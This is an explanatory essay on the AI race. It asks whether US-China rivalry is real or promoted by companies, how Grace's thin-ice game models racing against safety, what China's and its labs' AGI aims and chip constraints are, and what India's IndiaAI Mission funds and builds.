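Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race with China began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he thinks China's government is pursuing something else. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of whom stand to gain from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

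Transformer, drawing on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives many examples of companies using China to get something from Washington:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate, which was questioning him about a privacy scandal, that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
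- In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead.
- OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

Some of the claims were also doubtful. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That's hard to reconcile with the 23 to 1 American lead in private investment, unless he meant only government spending.

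Transformer's main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls, and has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses this and criticises that side too.

Companies' self-interest explains their lobbying better than it explains US policy. Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the world, has lobbied against the export controls, which cost it sales in a huge market. China could also be a threat without aiming for AGI, since an army or intelligence service could use a model well short of it. Some independent experts also see more of a race on the Chinese side than Ó hÉigeartaigh does. R. David Edelman, a technology official under President Obama, told Brookings that the idea of a race is a political and economic imperative in China, while American officials use it more as a justification after the fact.

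### Can winning be a mistake?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, raised a different objection in a 2023 Time article, "AI Is Not an Arms Race". She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. Nearly half of the more than 550 researchers in her survey had given at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction.

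She compares AI developers to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Each can walk or sprint, and sprinting makes the ice more likely to break under everybody. An example with invented numbers shows when sprinting makes sense. You and Bob drown together with a probability of 10% if you both walk, 30% if one of you sprints, and 50% if you both sprint. Arriving first is worth 100 and drowning is worth 0. If you move at the same speed, you are equally likely to arrive first.

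| What you and Bob do | Your average payoff if second place is worth 60 | Your average payoff if second place is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both walk | 72 | 54 |
| You sprint, Bob walks | 70 | 70 |
| You walk, Bob sprints | 42 | 14 |
| Both sprint | 40 | 30 |

If second place is worth 60, walking is your better choice whatever Bob does, since it scores 72 against 70 or 42 against 40. If second place is worth only 20, sprinting is better whatever he does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between Grace and Anthropic is therefore about how bad it would be for China to build transformative AI first, and how much danger rushing adds.

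In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) considers the objection that the people building AI say they are racing and are plainly moving fast. She accepts that they are hurrying, but denies that hurrying clearly serves even their own interests. She compares them to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

Her argument works better for countries than for companies. As she notes, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved. For them, second place may really be worth only 20, even if their country would be better off walking.

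### Who pays, who decides and whom do they cite?

Private money funds most of the race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, cited the military's small share of the spending to argue that there was no AI arms race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI has since grown from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31% a year. Growth that fast across the whole defence budget would suggest an arms race, but Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez that AI was still only about 1% of that budget. Even 1% of a trillion-dollar budget would be $10 billion, a little over 1% of the $764 billion that the largest American technology companies are expected to invest in 2026.

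The best reply to Scharre is that the armed forces can use the AI that companies have paid for. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy for "military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute. Scharre expects military competition in AI to be dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma, in which each side may automate more of its forces to keep up with the other until people can no longer control the pace of a war.

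Companies also decide when to release their models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The government could take over more of these decisions, but has mostly preferred not to. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the historian Niall Ferguson thinks rivalry with China largely explains why. If he is right, that rivalry keeps the race between American companies unregulated, and Washington won't control its companies until it has an agreement with Beijing.

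The reasons people give differ according to who is deciding:

| Decision | Who made it | Main rival cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chip exports, October 2022 | Biden administration | China | Transformer |
| Oppose California's safety bill, 2024 | Investors and companies | China | Transformer |
| Revoke Biden's order on AI, January 2025 | Trump | China, in a later defence of the decision | Transformer |
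| Spend record sums on data centres | Companies | Other American labs, in Chan's account | Brookings |
| Reject calls to slow down, September 2026 | Trump | China | *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* |

Competition with China dominates the government's decisions and the arguments companies make to the government. Competition with other American labs seems to matter more when companies spend their own money. Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order in January 2025 also fits Edelman's description of a justification added afterwards. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 model had proved Trump right, but DeepSeek released R1 on the same day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have been the reason.

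In early 2024 Chinese companies were so far behind in generative AI that many relied on a free model from Meta, yet the United States still took more than 60% of the world's new AI computing power that year. This is rough evidence that competition at home was enough to keep American companies building, though fear that China would catch up may have played a part.

### How a belief in a race can come true

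Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes cooperation harder and encourages people to neglect safety. Scharre argued similarly in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind. A government that believes it is in a race and acts on that belief can provoke the build-up it fears, as with the missile gap. In the First World War, Germany likewise developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French research, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant advantage.

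There is good evidence that something similar has happened with AI. According to the Wall Street Journal, American progress and tighter chip controls in late 2023 persuaded Chinese officials that their companies needed more help. Local governments subsidised computing power, and regulators loosened rules. In one month in the spring of 2024, ten government agencies called one leading company to urge it to develop Chinese models. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Xi Jinping told technology executives to concentrate on AI. In the United States, Sacks and others in turn used DeepSeek to argue for deregulation.

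But much of this might have happened anyway. By 2017 China had already set a goal of leading the world in AI, ChatGPT alarmed its leaders before the controls tightened, and Chinese companies wanted looser rules for commercial reasons. DeepSeek's money came largely from its founder's hedge fund. China's response was mainly an effort to catch up and spread AI through the economy, and as of 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash programme to reach AGI.

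The effect of the language itself is harder to show, because chip controls would have hurt China whatever Washington called the competition. The most direct evidence is a remark made at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, soon after the AI Action Plan appeared. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, and Transformer reported it second-hand.

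## How did China enter, and is it racing to AGI?

China entered the race with a national plan in 2017, fell behind when ChatGPT appeared, and by early 2025 had a model good enough to alarm Washington. Several of its leading companies now say they want to build AGI, and Alibaba says it wants superintelligence. The government's targets mostly aim to get people and businesses to use AI. The government also helps companies catch up at the frontier, but it doesn't seem to have organised a national rush to AGI, and a shortage of advanced chips would make one difficult.

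### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek

The 2017 plan aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, in the translation quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). China could achieve that without AGI, by leading in research and in the AI industry. Beijing already used 通用人工智能, the Chinese term that now means AGI, but in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks that in 2017 it could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". According to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, officials at the time were especially interested in facial recognition, which was central to state surveillance.

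When ChatGPT was released in late 2022, China's leaders saw that a system that writes fluently could help the Communist Party influence opinion, but could also weaken its control of information. They were cautious at first, restricting deepfakes and then censoring the inputs and outputs of generative models. Meanwhile, American models kept improving, and officials began to worry more about falling behind.

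The government was pressing for models developed in China by the spring of 2024, when ten agencies called one company in a single month. The internet regulator made it easier for companies to train models on computers abroad. Authorities assembled public data sets, and local governments held roadshows to find investors for start-ups. Some state-run data centres contained restricted American chips that officials had bought from resellers. These measures show urgency but not necessarily a race to AGI, because a government that only wanted to stop depending on American models would have done much the same.

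The breakthrough came from DeepSeek, a company that had received little of this help. Liang Wenfeng had founded it only about two years before it released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and it nearly matched OpenAI's best model at a fraction of the cost. "China finally has a model it can be proud of," Premier Li Qiang told officials. A month later, Xi Jinping met Liang and other executives and told them that AI could determine whether China was able to compete. More state support followed, including a plan to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing power by 2028.

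R1 weakened the belief in Washington that restricting chips would keep Chinese companies far behind. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans still haven't recovered from the shock. China is consistently months behind on benchmarks, but people still suspect that the benchmarks miss something.

### AI Plus and the models of 2026

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" initiative. AI devices, applications and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) are supposed to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The article also describes the 2030 target as AI entering 90% of sectors. That would be much easier to meet, because the health sector would count if one hospital used AI, even if most hospitals hadn't changed how they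 work.

On either reading, the targets measure use. If 700 of a province's 1,000 firms use an AI agent to answer customers, the province has reached 70%, even if the model behind the agent is a year out of date. A better model raises that share only if it leads more firms to adopt an agent.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 goes a little further, calling on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". It lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can't be read as meaning only those models, as it could in 2017. But AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, as Qian points out, and "explore" is a weak commitment compared with a target of 90%.

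The leading Chinese models of 2026 are very large, but they use only a small part of themselves at a time. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, gives these sizes:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters active at once | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
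| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 743 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |

This design is called a mixture of experts. Part of the model is divided into many sub-networks, the "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The amount of calculation depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so Kimi K3 does roughly 4% of the calculation that a model using all 2.8 trillion would. It still has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory, where they take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. This is why Chinese labs have also put a lot of work into storing parameters less precisely.

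周 takes these models as evidence that the gap with America keeps narrowing, and notes that Kimi K3 came fourth out of 189 models on Artificial Analysis's index. But a rank doesn't show how far behind a model is. In November even K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind the best American model.

### What does the leadership want?

Kyle Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want economic growth from AI. "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," he told the congressional committee in April 2026. He said they want a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, education, research and public services, and that the security agencies want it for attack and defence. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but he considers them exceptions in an industry that mostly has other goals.

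Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same argument. It describes Chinese companies competing to get more from each chip, spread their models widely and build AI into physical products such as cars and robots. Chan works at Brookings, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent support.

There is good evidence for the race to spread models. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) reports that in some weeks of 2026, Chinese open models had more than 30% of the market on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. In 2024 they had less than 2%. A standard task costs 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 on Claude Fable 5, although Fable is much more capable. The Chinese government has said it wants AI to be cheap so that the whole economy adopts it quickly.

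Brookings gives two reasons for China's approach, policy and necessity, but either would lead to much the same behaviour. A government that badly wanted AGI but had too few chips would also praise efficiency and adoption. Telling the two reasons apart requires cases where Beijing could have moved faster towards AGI and chose not to.

The best such case is Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, to protect Chinese chipmakers, after Washington relaxed its controls enough to allow the sales. The limits make good sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants its own supply of chips. It would have little reason to impose them if it expected AGI within two or three years and thought the first country to build it would dominate.

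Beijing also lets its best labs release their models for free. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its most advanced ones, so American companies and armed forces can download them too. A government that expected the next model to bring decisive power would probably want to keep it secret.

Others read the official record differently. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues that the leadership now considers AGI both achievable and necessary, and that it is pursuing both AGI and AI adoption. Part of the evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. This is weak evidence of government policy, because Alibaba sells computing power and has its own reasons to say so.

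Other evidence for the same view comes from the state. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who works on AGI, briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, at a meeting Xi chaired. The March 2026 plan adopted several ideas that Chinese AGI researchers had been promoting, such as swarms of cooperating agents. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for a slowdown and may not have reflected a change in policy, but somebody close to the leadership takes this risk seriously.

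China's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws in software automatically, is stronger evidence of a race. Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint. Z.ai claimed in August that it had matched Mythos, but in October Epoch AI still put its GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Beijing was responding directly to an American advance with obvious military uses, which it could have done without believing in AGI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* notes that he was mostly concerned with political control, foreign threats and dependence on foreign technology.

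Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that everything depends on it. This description fits the evidence best. The leadership wants to catch up with the most capable American models and react quickly when one of them looks dangerous, but it has many other uses for its money and chips. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found the leadership preoccupied with domestic AI adoption that it can monitor and steer.

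### What do the companies want?

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of maximising profit. After refusing outside money for years, the company raised $7.4 billion in the largest private AI financing in Chinese history. It hopes to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. But DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so doubling would bring it to a tenth of what Anthropic had then.

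Alibaba has the most explicit plan. In a speech in September 2025, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates in full, Eddie Wu called AGI inevitable and only a beginning. He described three stages on the way to superintelligence:

1. Models learn from the text that people have written and come close to the best humans in many subjects.
2. They use tools and write software to carry out tasks for people. Wu thought AI had reached this stage.
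3. They learn directly from the physical world, improve their own training methods and designs, and surpass humans.

In February 2025, seven months before the roadmap, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (more than $53 billion) over three years to expand its cloud computing and AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2025). People often connect this investment with Wu's speech. In September, Alibaba (2025) said that it would spend more than it had promised. The same data centres can train a superintelligence or run an online shop's chatbot, and Wu was speaking at a conference for his cloud customers. He told them that the world might eventually have only five or six cloud platforms big enough for the new era. The speech was partly a sales pitch, though he may still believe what he said.

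Alibaba has since gone further, with plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up from 2.4 trillion in its current best, and more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. It also claims progress in recursive self-improvement. In a press release, Alibaba (2026) describes a month-long automated run in which its Qwen3.8-Max model prepared data, ran experiments and diagnosed its errors over 33 cycles, and its score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 40 to 45. That would be impressive if outsiders confirmed it, but 33 cycles of a model improving its own training are a long way from the runaway process that people fear.

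Z.ai has a similar aim. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba would be an exception, at least in its public statements.

Many Chinese researchers also mean something different by AGI. According to Qian, American labs mostly expect to reach it by automating programming and AI research, so that each model helps build a better one. Chinese researchers more often expect AI to need a body. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes a loop in which a model predicts how the world will respond to an action, a robot carries out the action, and the result goes back into training. This loop would be much slower than one that uses only software, because a robot can try an action only so many times a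 day.

Qian suspects that circumstances have shaped both theories, with each side's experts favouring the route that suits their country's strengths. China has factories but few advanced chips, and America has the reverse. Some companies don't fit this pattern. DeepSeek has shown little interest in robots, and Google DeepMind builds the kind of models that robots would need. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax, which its peers consider purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American lab might have called this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but MiniMax barely discussed it in those terms.

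The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The contrast still holds for the Chinese government, but as of late 2026 it no longer holds for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

### How much does the state help?

The state gives AI companies a lot of money and computing power, but little of it is clearly for AGI. enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, relaying the New York Times, reports that a technology park near Beijing gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2000 to 2023, which averages less than $8 billion a year. The state and its banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, so that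 average probably understates current support.

Wuhan comes closer to deliberate support for AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the city's AGI initiatives, which expose AI to real-world problems to make it more general. CSET gives a projection of 30 exaflops for the total capacity of the city's computing networks in 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals the capacity of about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This public resource is substantial, but it is spread over several networks and is small compared with the largest American data centres.

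The state has also become involved with DeepSeek. In May 2026 Bloomberg named a national AI fund as a likely investor, with about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding*. An investment like that gives officials influence over a company that wants AGI, but we can't infer from it whether they share that goal or just want a strong national champion.

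### What does the chip supply permit?

China's companies cannot currently match American spending, and money isn't their only problem. Alibaba's original plan to spend 380 billion yuan averages about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times as much. Alibaba is now speeding up. It had spent half the money by mid-2026, slightly ahead of schedule, and Goldman Sachs forecasts that it will spend 209 billion yuan (about $29 billion) in its 2027 financial year, according to *阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (National Business Daily, 2026). That would still be less than a fifth of the four American companies' 2026 average.

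Alibaba's target of 20 gigawatts also looks harder to reach than the announcement suggests. Goldman estimates that the company has 5 to 6 gigawatts now and will add 1 to 2 a year. Even at 2 gigawatts a year, it would have only about 18 by the end of 2032, so it would have to build faster later on to reach 20. Wu said that global shortages were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand.

Liang told his investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint, and that China lacked resources more than know-how. Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly but cannot yet make enough advanced chips. Chan cited plans to raise output within one or two years from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year, each a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips. But without the most advanced machines, a high proportion of the chips are faulty.

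The shortage is a problem for Jamestown's view that China needn't choose between AGI and adoption, because a chip that is serving users cannot train a model at the same time. The head of Alibaba's data centres said in August 2026 that almost all of its chips were busy training models or serving users. If AI Plus succeeds, more chips will be needed to serve users. Adoption may also help AGI research by bringing in revenue and data, as Wu expects, but the chips are needed before that benefit arrives.

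Alibaba has no spare chips, yet as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. Local governments built many data centres to meet official targets, often without enough demand or a good enough electricity connection, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*. The new Five-Year Plan tries to stop this by giving the central government more say over where computing power goes. This seems meant mainly to avoid waste, but a national AGI project would need the same authority.

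Such a project could narrow the gap with America even without more chips. Suppose four Chinese labs each have a sixteenth of the leading American lab's computing power. If the government gave all four labs' computing power to one of them, that lab would have a quarter as much as the American leader. The other three would have to stop training large models, and China would lose the domestic competition that produced DeepSeek. Chip supply limits what China can do, but Beijing has so far chosen to do less than its supply allows.

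### What would show that Beijing had changed its aim?

The most informative signs would be decisions that cost Beijing something it now values, such as widespread adoption or a protected chip industry.

| What to watch | Situation in 2026 | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Division of chips | Many companies and cities compete for them | The state gives most of the best chips to one or two labs |
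| Imported chips | Beijing has limited purchases to help Chinese chipmakers | It buys all it can get, even if Chinese chipmakers suffer |
| State money | Subsidies, funds and shares in companies | The state pays directly for training runs as large as America's |
| Official targets | Rates of adoption, with AGI as something to explore | A deadline and a budget for AGI |
| Publication of models | Leading labs publish their best weights | The state orders them to keep the best models secret |

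No single change would settle whether China is racing to AGI. A company may keep a model closed to make more money from it, and Beijing might buy more foreign chips because domestic production had fallen short. A change in how chips are divided would be the hardest to explain without such a race, especially if ordinary businesses lost computing power they needed to meet the AI Plus targets.

Speeches and slogans are much less reliable. A mention of AGI in an official plan may refer to robots in care homes, and state-backed labs sometimes present their AGI research as part of AI Plus to win support. A company can also automate its own research without mentioning AGI, as MiniMax shows, so Qian recommends tracking what the systems can do. Doing so would reveal progress towards AGI sooner than reading the documents, but it wouldn't show whether Beijing had ordered it.

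A secret state programme is harder to rule out, but it would need a great many advanced chips. If DeepSeek and Alibaba suddenly had fewer chips while Chinese factories were producing more, the rest would be going to someone else, possibly such a programme.

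## How did India enter, and what is it trying to build?

India entered the race in March 2024, when its cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission. The programme gives start-ups and universities cheap access to chips and supports models that work in Indian languages. The government wants to make AI useful to India's 1.45 billion people, not to reach AGI before the United States or China. It also wants to depend less on models, chips and cloud services that foreigners could withdraw. In June 2026, Indian users lost access to two of the world's most capable models for more than two weeks.

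### What the Mission pays for

The Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore. A crore is ten million, so this is nearly 104 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion. The rupee has since fallen, and by mid-2026 the same sum was worth about $1.1 billion. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Budget (₹ crore) | Share |
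|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Data sets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The government has been slow to spend this money. It spent ₹19 crore in the financial year that ended in March 2025, cut the next year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the year after that. The spending and revised budgets for these three years come to less than 18% of the five-year total.

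Fifteen private companies rent out computing time through a public portal, and the government pays part of the bill. In February 2026 the portal offered 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, and 1,050 of Google's equivalent chips, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government publication. Users pay ₹65 (about 70 cents) an hour for a GPU, while the government puts world prices above ₹200. Estimates of India's size in AI are rough. Financial Express reports that the programme had more than 45,000 GPUs by June, but *India's Data Centre Capacity Soars 4x to 1,500 MW, Fueling AI Boom* gives 38,231. The same article puts the country's data-centre capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, less than half of JPMorganChase's figure of 3.6.

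By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If that figure includes all subsidised use, the programme's 38,000 GPUs could supply it in about ten days (9.3 million ÷ 38,000 ≈ 245 hours). Nearly 80% of the programme's GPUs are unused, according to a report cited by Financial Express.

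Yet in June, BharatGen, a government-backed model developer, was still waiting for GPUs to train a planned trillion-parameter model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, *Modi’s high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026). Chips can sit idle during a shortage because training a very large model takes thousands of them wired together, and spare capacity scattered among 15 companies may not be much use for that.

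### From DeepSeek to the New Delhi summit

On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the Indian government called for proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt. It promised computing at under ₹100 an hour after a 40% subsidy. The Mission had included money for Indian models ten months earlier, so DeepSeek can't have been the original reason. But the timing suggests that R1 encouraged the government, since if a young Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI, perhaps an Indian one could too.

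The government first chose 12 proposals. By August 2026 it was backing 20, of which 12 were for large models that handle images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models.

Several Indian developers showed their work in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in an annual series of international AI meetings and the first in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi praised three new Indian models. AFP's *India chases 'DeepSeek moment' with homegrown AI models* (2026) describes two language models from Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, a multilingual model from BharatGen, and speech models from Gnani.ai. Modi also tried on Sarvam's AI glasses and asked whether they spoke Gujarati, his native language.

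The largest commitments at the summit were for infrastructure. Companies promised more than $200 billion, including $110 billion from the Indian conglomerate Reliance and tens of billions from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Foreign cloud companies will build and run most of this infrastructure, so India will host a lot of computing power that Indians don't control.

### How good are the Indian models?

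The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026). They are on the same index on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47 in November.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam M | Sarvam AI | 23.6 billion | Early general model, adapted from France's Mistral Small | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam AI | About 30 billion | Smaller model for Indian languages | 12 |
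| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI | 106 billion | Reasoning and 22 Indian languages | 18 |
| BharatGen models | BharatGen | Billions, with a trillion planned | Research, start-ups and public services | No comparable score |
| EKA-1 | Socket AI | 26 billion | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, including on offline systems | No comparable score |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | About 2 and 5 billion | Specialised and offline uses | No comparable score |
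| Vachana | Gnani.ai | No figure | Speech in Indian languages, for example in customer service | Not applicable |

Sarvam 105B is much better than its predecessor but still far from the frontier. It uses about a tenth as many parameters at a time as Kimi K3 (10.3 billion, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*). Artificial Analysis revises its tests, so scores from April and November aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible revision would close the 29-point gap with China.

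The index mostly tests knowledge, coding and reasoning in English, which isn't what these models are mainly for. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) explains that the government wants models trained on Indian languages and local data. A better test would compare how accurately Sarvam, Gemini and Claude answer a farmer's spoken question in Marathi. If Sarvam were more accurate, a low score on the index would matter much less, but otherwise India would have to justify the model on grounds of control or cost.

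### The cost of one frontier training run

India can afford to train small and medium-sized models. Socket AI trained EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so EKA-1 would have needed 6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10^24 calculations. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. The run would take about 800,000 GPU-hours, or 34 days on 1,000 GPUs, and would cost about $550,000 at ₹65 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. The computing cost would be lower if EKA-1 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

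A frontier training run costs between $100 million and $1 billion, according to ThePrint. The next table compares both ends of that range with India's resources, assuming the whole cost is chip rental at ₹200 (about $2.10) an hour.

| | $100 million run | $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the Mission's entire budget would buy | 11 | 1.1 |
| GPU-hours needed | 48 million | 476 million |
| Time on all 38,000 GPUs | 52 days | 17 months |

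India could pay for one of the cheaper runs if it could connect enough of the chips and was willing to give most of them to one developer. It has chosen to fund many projects instead. The foundation-model budget is about $207 million, or about $10 million for each of the 20 models. Even if the Mission's entire computing budget were also split among them, each would get about $34 million in total over five years, roughly a third of the price of the cheapest frontier run.

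One successful training run wouldn't keep India at the frontier either, because a lab also needs chips for experiments, for the next model and for its users. According to Convergence Now's *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*, Singh, the Mission's first chief executive, said the roughly 62,000 GPUs then in India were enough to train its first models. But he said serving 100 to 200 million people would take at least 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. The United States has about a hundred times as many high-end GPUs as India.

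Private investors haven't filled the gap. After the summit, SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz and several others declined to invest in Sarvam. In June, Sarvam was still raising about $300 million, with help from Nvidia. That's a lot for an Indian start-up, but DeepSeek raised almost 25 times as much in 2026.

Sharad Sanghi, who runs the Indian cloud company Neysa, points out that India reached the Moon and Mars far more cheaply than Western countries did. He thinks it could also build competitive AI with less money. Indian engineers are certainly cheaper, but unlike the distance to Mars, the standard for competitive AI rises as rivals spend more, so a low-cost model that is competitive in 2026 could be well behind by 2028.

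### Should India own its models?

*India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) describes the case for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds and runs under its own control. If India relied entirely on foreign models, foreign governments and companies could decide whether it had access, what prices it paid and which features it received. India would also know little about how those models handled its citizens' data.

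In 2025 Microsoft blocked Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian backing, from accessing its own data because of sanctions, in a standoff that lasted a week. India's worry about losing access to foreign technology goes back further, to the restrictions other countries placed on sensitive technology after its 1974 nuclear test. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* argues that each such refusal eventually pushed India to develop its own technology.

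But an Indian model running on Microsoft's cloud wouldn't have helped Nayara. About a third of Indian government systems, including the digital vault where citizens keep identity documents, use foreign clouds. An Indian company that owns its model can still lose the use of it if somebody else controls the servers or stops selling replacement chips.

Others think India should build applications and leave the frontier to richer countries. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services, argue that practical uses would create more value. Palit and Kaur cite two discouraging precedents. A state chipmaker that India founded in 1976 failed to produce the desired results. The government's 2020 ban on TikTok initially helped Indian video apps such as Chingari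 and Mitron, but they failed to match TikTok's algorithm or global success.

Both sides have money at stake. Infosys and TCS, two of India's largest IT services companies, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into products they sell. Sarvam and Indian data-centre companies gain from subsidies for domestic AI.

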